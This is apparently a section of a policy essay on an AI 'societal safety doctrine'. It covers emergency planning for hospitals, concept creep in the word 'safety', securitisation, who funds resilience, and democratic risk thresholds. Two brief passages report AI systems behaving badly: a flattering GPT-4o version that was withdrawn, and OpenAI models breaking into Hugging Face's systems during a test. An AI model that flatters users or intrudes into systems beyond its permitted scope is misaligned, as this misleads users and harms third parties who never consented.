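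Governments could instead leave the matter to general emergency planning. American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must already have an emergency plan for all hazards and test it twice a year. A ward that can work on paper can keep working regardless of why its computers failed. This approach needs no definition of a frontier model and doesn't go out of date when training gets cheaper. It also avoids creating another body that would compete with existing ones for money.

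For the hospital outage, this is the strongest of the three positions, and it needs only small additions. Planners would need the right to know which suppliers hospitals share, at least one exercise each year with the AI switched off, and a contact at the developer who will answer the phone. Existing emergency powers can't guarantee that contact if the developer is abroad.

General planning is much weaker against an engineered pandemic, where protection depends more on the rules for developers, and against a slow loss of skill, which never triggers an emergency plan. A doctrine could therefore be quite short. It would leave outages to emergency planners and the most dangerous models to AI laws, and assign someone to rank the functions that share a supplier and watch for losses that neither planners nor regulators are looking for.

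## What could go wrong with such a doctrine?

The objections to a societal safety doctrine are about what governments and companies might use the doctrine to justify. Few people would object to its aims, such as keeping hospitals open and water running.

### When everything counts as safety

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the way words about harm gradually come to cover more. In the 1970s, bullying meant aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. The word later expanded to milder cases, such as single or unintended acts (vertical creep), and to new kinds of behaviour, such as adults shunning a colleague and abuse online (horizontal creep).

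*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that the meaning of "safety" has expanded in discussions of AI. It compares this usage with that of safety science, the engineering discipline behind many industrial safety standards, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Harm to health usually means death, injury or severe psychological damage such as trauma. In AI, the paper says, safety has spread horizontally to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically to less severe ones, including effects on users' moods and emotional wellbeing.

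By that baseline, a narrow societal safety doctrine barely expands what counts as safety, because it still covers harm to health and property. A blackout that stops dialysis machines harms health, and a burnt-out relay is damaged property. Adding fair elections would be horizontal creep, which extends a concept to new kinds of harm. Adding mild emotional dependence on chatbots would be vertical creep, which extends it to less severe harm.

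Some critics think the word "safety" already covers too much. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had extended safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine a workplace safety agency that also had to prevent discrimination and look after people who had been laid off.

Fearnley and Habli see a benefit in the expansion, because a developer who can't simply call a product "safe" has to specify which harms it has considered. But they warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word may stop being useful in practice. They don't say whether the expansion is good or bad overall.

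A doctrine that lists too many services may leave each with too little money for a working fallback. Suppose a government has 120 million to spend and a fallback costs 12 million per service. It can fund fallbacks for ten services. If the doctrine lists forty, an equal share is only 3 million, which might pay for a written plan but not for the equipment to carry it out.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the best defence of a wide concept in *What Is AI Safety?*. They count research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI, so work on biased hiring software counts, as does work on bioweapons. They reject the view that the field is only about catastrophes from future systems. They also reject defining it as a branch of safety engineering, a definition that would exclude much of the work on philosophy and regulation.

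They judge a concept partly by whether using it helps to reduce harm. A definition doesn't hurt anyone directly, but it can affect which projects get money and which experts officials consult. For example, officials who don't think of privacy as a safety matter may never consult a privacy researcher when writing the rules.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also say that their concept does not cover everything. It leaves out much of the work on who may legitimately hold power, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on using AI to help people flourish.

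This is a good argument for studying many harms, but a doctrine also has to rank them. Researchers can study privacy and pandemics at the same time, but a city with one repair crew has to choose which pumping station to fix first. A government can accept the broad concept for research and still promise emergency protection to only a few services.

### Emergency language and emergency powers

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival to justify exceptional measures. It works only if enough people accept the claim. A leader can then, for example, bypass parliament or restrict protests, even if the danger is invented. Desecuritisation returns the issue to ordinary debate.

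Claims of grave danger are easy to make about AI, since some serious researchers think it could end humanity. Suppose a law lets an official disconnect a data centre to stop a harmful AI agent. A government that is losing an election could call the opposition's campaign agents a threat to democracy and cut them off a week before the vote. A court might overturn the order a month later, after the election.

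In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) raised a similar concern about strict licensing and surveillance of AI models, which he expected to concentrate power. He wanted to balance defending society with "empowering society to defend itself". His argument is mainly against controls at the source and is much weaker against adaptation, which often gives hospitals, firms and households the means to protect themselves.

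Norway is a good place to look for securitisation, because its governments have used samfunnssikkerhet, or societal safety, in planning for over twenty years. Engen compared how two white papers and two commission reports treated societal safety, and looked in them for references to existential danger, a sense of urgency and calls to act.

| Document | How it treats societal safety | Security language |
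|---|---|---|
| White paper of 2020–21 | As prevention and resilience against many kinds of danger | Moderate |
| Defence Commission, 2023 | As part of national defence | Strong |
| Total Preparedness Commission, 2023 | As keeping civilian services running | Weaker and less military |
| *Total preparedness* white paper, 2025 | As part of readiness for crises and war | Stronger and more explicit than before |

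Engen found that the 2025 white paper doesn't explicitly discuss samfunnssikkerhet, and he concludes that Norwegian policy is moving towards national security. The same white paper is one of the best working models for an AI doctrine, so a country that copied it might also copy its military emphasis.

The evidence for this shift is modest. Engen calls the study preliminary, and he gives no word counts or coding rules that would let someone else repeat it. He also describes the 2025 white paper as balanced in one place and defence-oriented in another. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came between the first document and the other three, so stronger language may simply reflect a greater danger.

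Using strong language is also different from using exceptional powers, and Engen didn't measure the latter. He thinks all four documents are meant to balance security with democratic values through open decisions, clear accountability and public debate, but he leaves open whether Norway does this in practice.

The best reply to this objection is that most preparation needs no exceptional powers. Ordinary law allows a government to buy spare relays, clean the air in schools and train nurses to work without AI. These measures also make drastic action less tempting, because a minister has less reason to seize a data centre if hospitals can work without it.

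Norway's response to the terrorist attacks of 22 July 2011 suggests that even a real attack doesn't have to lead to securitisation. Its leaders stressed democracy, openness and compassion, and people gathered with roses to show unity. But some measures against AI incidents need special powers, and good intentions do little to prevent the misuse of those powers.

### Who pays for resilience?

An AI company can keep the profit from a product it releases while a town has to buy backup pumps in case the product fails, even if nobody intended this.

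The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, set out its resilience programme in 2026. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, describes the aim as reducing AI's risks so that society can get the most benefit from it. The programme starts with four areas:

- preventing engineered pandemics,
- protecting critical systems from cyberattacks, especially those of organisations with little money,
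- keeping AI models truthful, reliable and under human control, and
- studying how AI affects young people.

The OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, over twenty times the value of AISI's seed grants for protecting societal systems. In autumn 2026 its home page still linked to Zaremba's essay as the latest news about the programme.

Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes that its early team thought AI's benefits depended primarily on solving alignment. He now considers it only part of the task. He compares AI to electricity, which reached part of Manhattan in 1882 from Thomas Edison's new Pearl Street power station. Shocks killed workers and bystanders before insulated wires, circuit breakers, testing laboratories and wiring codes made electricity safe enough for a child to switch on a light.

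The comparison partly supports the objection, because the people who died had not all chosen to take the risk. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, criticises that order of events in *To get AI right, it should be a right* (2025), where he says that people considered the social effects of earlier technologies "long after they were widely adopted".

OpenAI argues that society has to learn about AI by using it. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases systems in steps, watches what happens, and gives people time to adapt before the next step. In its newsletter, *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* similarly warns governments that waiting for certainty can give an advantage to competitors who are "learning by doing".

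This argument has some merit. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o after users noticed the problem. But in such cases the users are also the test subjects, and learning from mistakes works only if the mistakes are small enough to recover from. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects that OpenAI assumes AI will progress without sudden jumps. If a new model can do something dangerous that no earlier model could, experience with the earlier ones may not help much.

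Learning by use also puts people at risk who never agreed to it. A user accepts a chatbot's terms, and a hospital signs a contract for an AI assistant, but the hospital's patients may not know the hospital uses one. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in which Hugging Face had no part.

People may take risks that aren't worth taking when someone else pays for the protection. Suppose that each year an AI assistant saves private hospitals 20 million and earns its supplier 20 million in profit, while taxpayers spend 50 million on training and spare beds in case it fails. The hospitals and the supplier gain, so they go ahead, although the country loses 10 million a year overall. If they had to pay the 50 million themselves, they would find a cheaper fallback or give up the assistant.

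OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a broad resilience plan across the US government, which taxpayers would presumably fund. OpenAI's own $1 billion cyberdefence offer, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, consists partly of discounts on its products, so a water company that accepts it may become safer but also come to depend on OpenAI.

The foundation is also helping to spread the technology. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, the two foundations have announced a $50 million partnership to help cities use frontier AI in public services. This could improve those services, but each participating city will need a way to cope if the AI fails.

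Funders also choose which dangers get attention. None of the foundation's four initial areas deals directly with what a hospital does when a shared AI model stops working, though the foundation plans to expand.

Independent groups sometimes get money from the industry too. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. In September 2026, the next wave of that money depended on AI companies' stock market listings. This is a good reason to fund some of the work from a separate source, though it doesn't mean that such groups will go easy on the companies.

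The best reply to the cost objection is that people need protection now, whoever ought to pay for it. A city that refused to buy respirators until a court had decided who should pay would leave its nurses unprotected. A court may also be unable to make the developer pay, for example if criminals use a free open-weight model whose developer has no money or is beyond the court's reach. And many defences also protect against dangers that no AI company created, such as natural pandemics.

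This justifies public spending on defence, but it doesn't justify excusing companies from paying. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, similarly argues that safety needs broad cooperation, but that sharing the responsibility must not make the leading developers less accountable.

### How safe is safe enough?

No budget can remove every risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) say that AI companies and some AI safety organisations are making that decision themselves. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They say the United States, by contrast, set its limits for nuclear power through broad democratic debate, even during an arms race.

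Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped develop the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr thought engineers should estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, and the public's representatives should decide how much of that risk to accept. He considered it a sign of an autocratic society when technical experts made both judgments.

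For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people normally accept in daily life. In a country of 10 million, that would allow 1,000 deaths a year. He wanted designers to aim far lower, but the example shows why an engineer shouldn't set the limit alone.

A single risk figure can also fail to distinguish steady, small losses from rare disasters. Suppose one AI system causes 10 deaths a year in a country of 10 million, while another causes none for 99 years and then 1,000 in one day. Each person's average yearly risk is one in a million from either system, but the second could overwhelm the country's hospitals. A threshold therefore has to cover both the risk to each person and the chance of a disaster that kills many at once. Starr thought democracies weighed both, while autocracies and armed forces put too much weight on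 the chance of such a disaster.

Once somebody has set a threshold, engineers can design to it. Industrial standards grade safety equipment by how often it fails when needed. At the third of four levels, an emergency shutdown should fail no more than once in 1,000 times it is needed.

Khlaaf and Myers West find that frontier safety frameworks lack this precision. A company may promise that its model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without specifying how many deaths would count as one or how small the chance must be. In older industries, a safety case is an evidence-backed argument that a system meets a threshold for a particular use. Google DeepMind's framework instead used safety cases to help set the threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West call this safety co-option. A company uses an established term for a weaker check and gains some of the trust that the original earned.

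They are most concerned about the armed forces. They think that fear of falling behind China has become an excuse to adopt unreliable AI, and that low military standards could later spread to policing and energy.

Some of their argument is out of date, because they treat dangerous AI abilities as largely speculative and AI models have since broken into real companies' systems. These break-ins weaken their case against preparing for such abilities, but make their question about who sets the limits more urgent.

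The nuclear comparison also works better for some dangers than for others. A government can set a numerical limit for outages and check it with live tests that measure how many patients a hospital treats without its AI assistant, but no test can measure a model's chance of helping to cause a pandemic.

OpenAI now accepts much of the complaint about who decides. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. He calls for mandatory national safety requirements, independent verification, and shared standards for when to slow or stop development. He also backs four California bills, some of which he admits OpenAI did not previously endorse.

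This is a real change for a company that opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, in 2024. But Lehane also wants AI companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, which would leave the decision with the industry until Congress acts. And if the companies set the passing mark, even a mandatory test doesn't settle how much harm the public will accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West want bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and judges to decide the question. They accept that this can take years or even decades. AI changes too fast for that, so a government would have to start with provisional limits and revise them.

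### Design choices that would answer the objections

Each objection points to a rule that lawmakers could write into a doctrine, though none of the rules is a complete answer.

| Problem | Design choice | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The list of things to protect keeps growing | A maximum number of protected functions | Slow harms may not make the list |
| Emergency powers outlast the emergency | Automatic expiry dates | Parliament may renew them out of habit |
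| The public pays for risks that companies create | A charge on AI suppliers | The charge can't reach everyone who creates a risk |
| Companies decide how much risk is acceptable | Limits set in public by elected representatives | Some risks are too uncertain to measure |

The capped list that Raieste and colleagues propose would help here. If parliament set the limit at 12 functions, adding a thirteenth would mean removing another or voting extra money. Slow harms, such as lost skills or declining trust in elections, could go on a separate watch list. The government would have to measure them regularly and publish the results, but they would not justify emergency powers. The watch list could be long because measuring a harm usually costs much less than building a fallback.

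Parliament could limit each order to disconnect a data centre to a few hours and require a public report on every use. It could also make the law behind such orders expire after three years unless parliament passed it again. Expiry dates are only a partial safeguard, because legislatures can keep renewing a law. The US Congress repeatedly renewed some surveillance powers from the Patriot Act of 2001 before they lapsed in 2020. Parliament could therefore also ban some uses outright, such as disconnecting a political party during an election campaign or policing opinion.

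A government could recover costs by charging suppliers according to how many services depend on them. Suppose preparing 100 hospitals for AI failures costs 30 million a year, and three suppliers serve 60, 30 and 10 of them. The suppliers would pay 18 million, 9 million and 3 million. The largest should perhaps pay even more, because its failure would be the hardest for other hospitals to absorb. Suppliers would probably pass on some of the charge in higher prices, but hospitals would at least see the full cost of the product before buying it.

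Lehane suggests a different way to share the money in Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), where he says AI companies need to share the wealth they create, much as Alaska shares its oil and gas revenue with residents. Equal payments to everyone might make AI more popular, but they wouldn't give suppliers a reason to be more reliable, and they wouldn't direct money to the hospitals most at risk. A supplier charge does both if an independent body spends the money. Taxpayers would still have to cover the risk from free models whose developers a government can't charge.

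Parliament could start by publicly setting limits on outages, which are easier to measure. It might allow an AI failure to leave up to 5% of urgent patients untreated for over four hours, at most once in ten years. A randomly selected citizens' panel, like the one Taiwan used for deepfake advertisements, could recommend the figures within months. Engineers and hospital managers would work out how to meet them, and live tests would show whether they had succeeded. If they hadn't, the health minister would have to fund the repairs or ask parliament, in public, to accept a higher risk.
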